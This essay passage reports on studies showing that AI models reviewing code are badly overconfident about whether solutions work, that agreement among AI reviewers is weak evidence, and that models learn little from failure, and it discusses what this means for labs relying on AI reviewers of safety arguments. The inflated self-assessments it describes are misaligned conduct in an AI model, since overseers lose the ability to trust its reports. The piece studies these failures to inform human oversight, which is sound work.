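Labs increasingly use AI models to check work that people don't have time to read, including tests of other models. But AI models have been badly overconfident about their own work, so an AI reviewer may misjudge risk even if it doesn't share the staff's pride in past releases.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of the same model reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77 per cent, but only 22 per cent of its solutions worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 per cent, and 35 per cent of its solutions worked. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates averaged 61 per cent, and 27 per cent of its solutions worked.

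Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the gap from 55 to 40 points for Gemini, from 39 to 26 for GPT and from 34 to 20 for Claude, at roughly twice the cost. With GPT, however, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so the model had become less confident without getting better at spotting failures. *Categorical Confidence* raised the same worry about people. Gemini and Claude did lower their estimates more for the failed solutions, but with so few tasks the difference could have been chance.

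Agreement between AI reviewers was also weak evidence that they were right. When the three models predicted success before seeing any solution, they agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. When told to find bugs, they agreed on 44 per cent, and 38 per cent of the shared predictions were correct. A lab that had three models approve a safety argument might mistake a shared error for three independent opinions.

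In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming jobs, one after another, that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose jobs that the model had an even chance of being able to do. After seeing their earlier results, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and turned down more jobs, which greatly improved their profits. Others, such as GPT-4.1, hardly changed. By the ninth job, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

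The models usually made sensible choices given their own estimates, but lost money because the estimates were too high. In a separate test on longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

The far more capable models the labs have since released may be better calibrated, although Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they could do. The Claude models did show a trend of improvement. Both studies also used programming tasks, where a test shows whether the answer is right. An overconfident AI reviewer would be harder to catch when judging a safety argument, which has no such test.

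A lab can still get useful work from these reviewers if it asks them for specific flaws that a person can check. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a fix added a piece of data in one place but another part of the program still left it out. The ordinary reviewer had given the same fix an 85 per cent chance of being correct. A person could confirm the flaw by reading the code, without trusting either reviewer's probability estimate.
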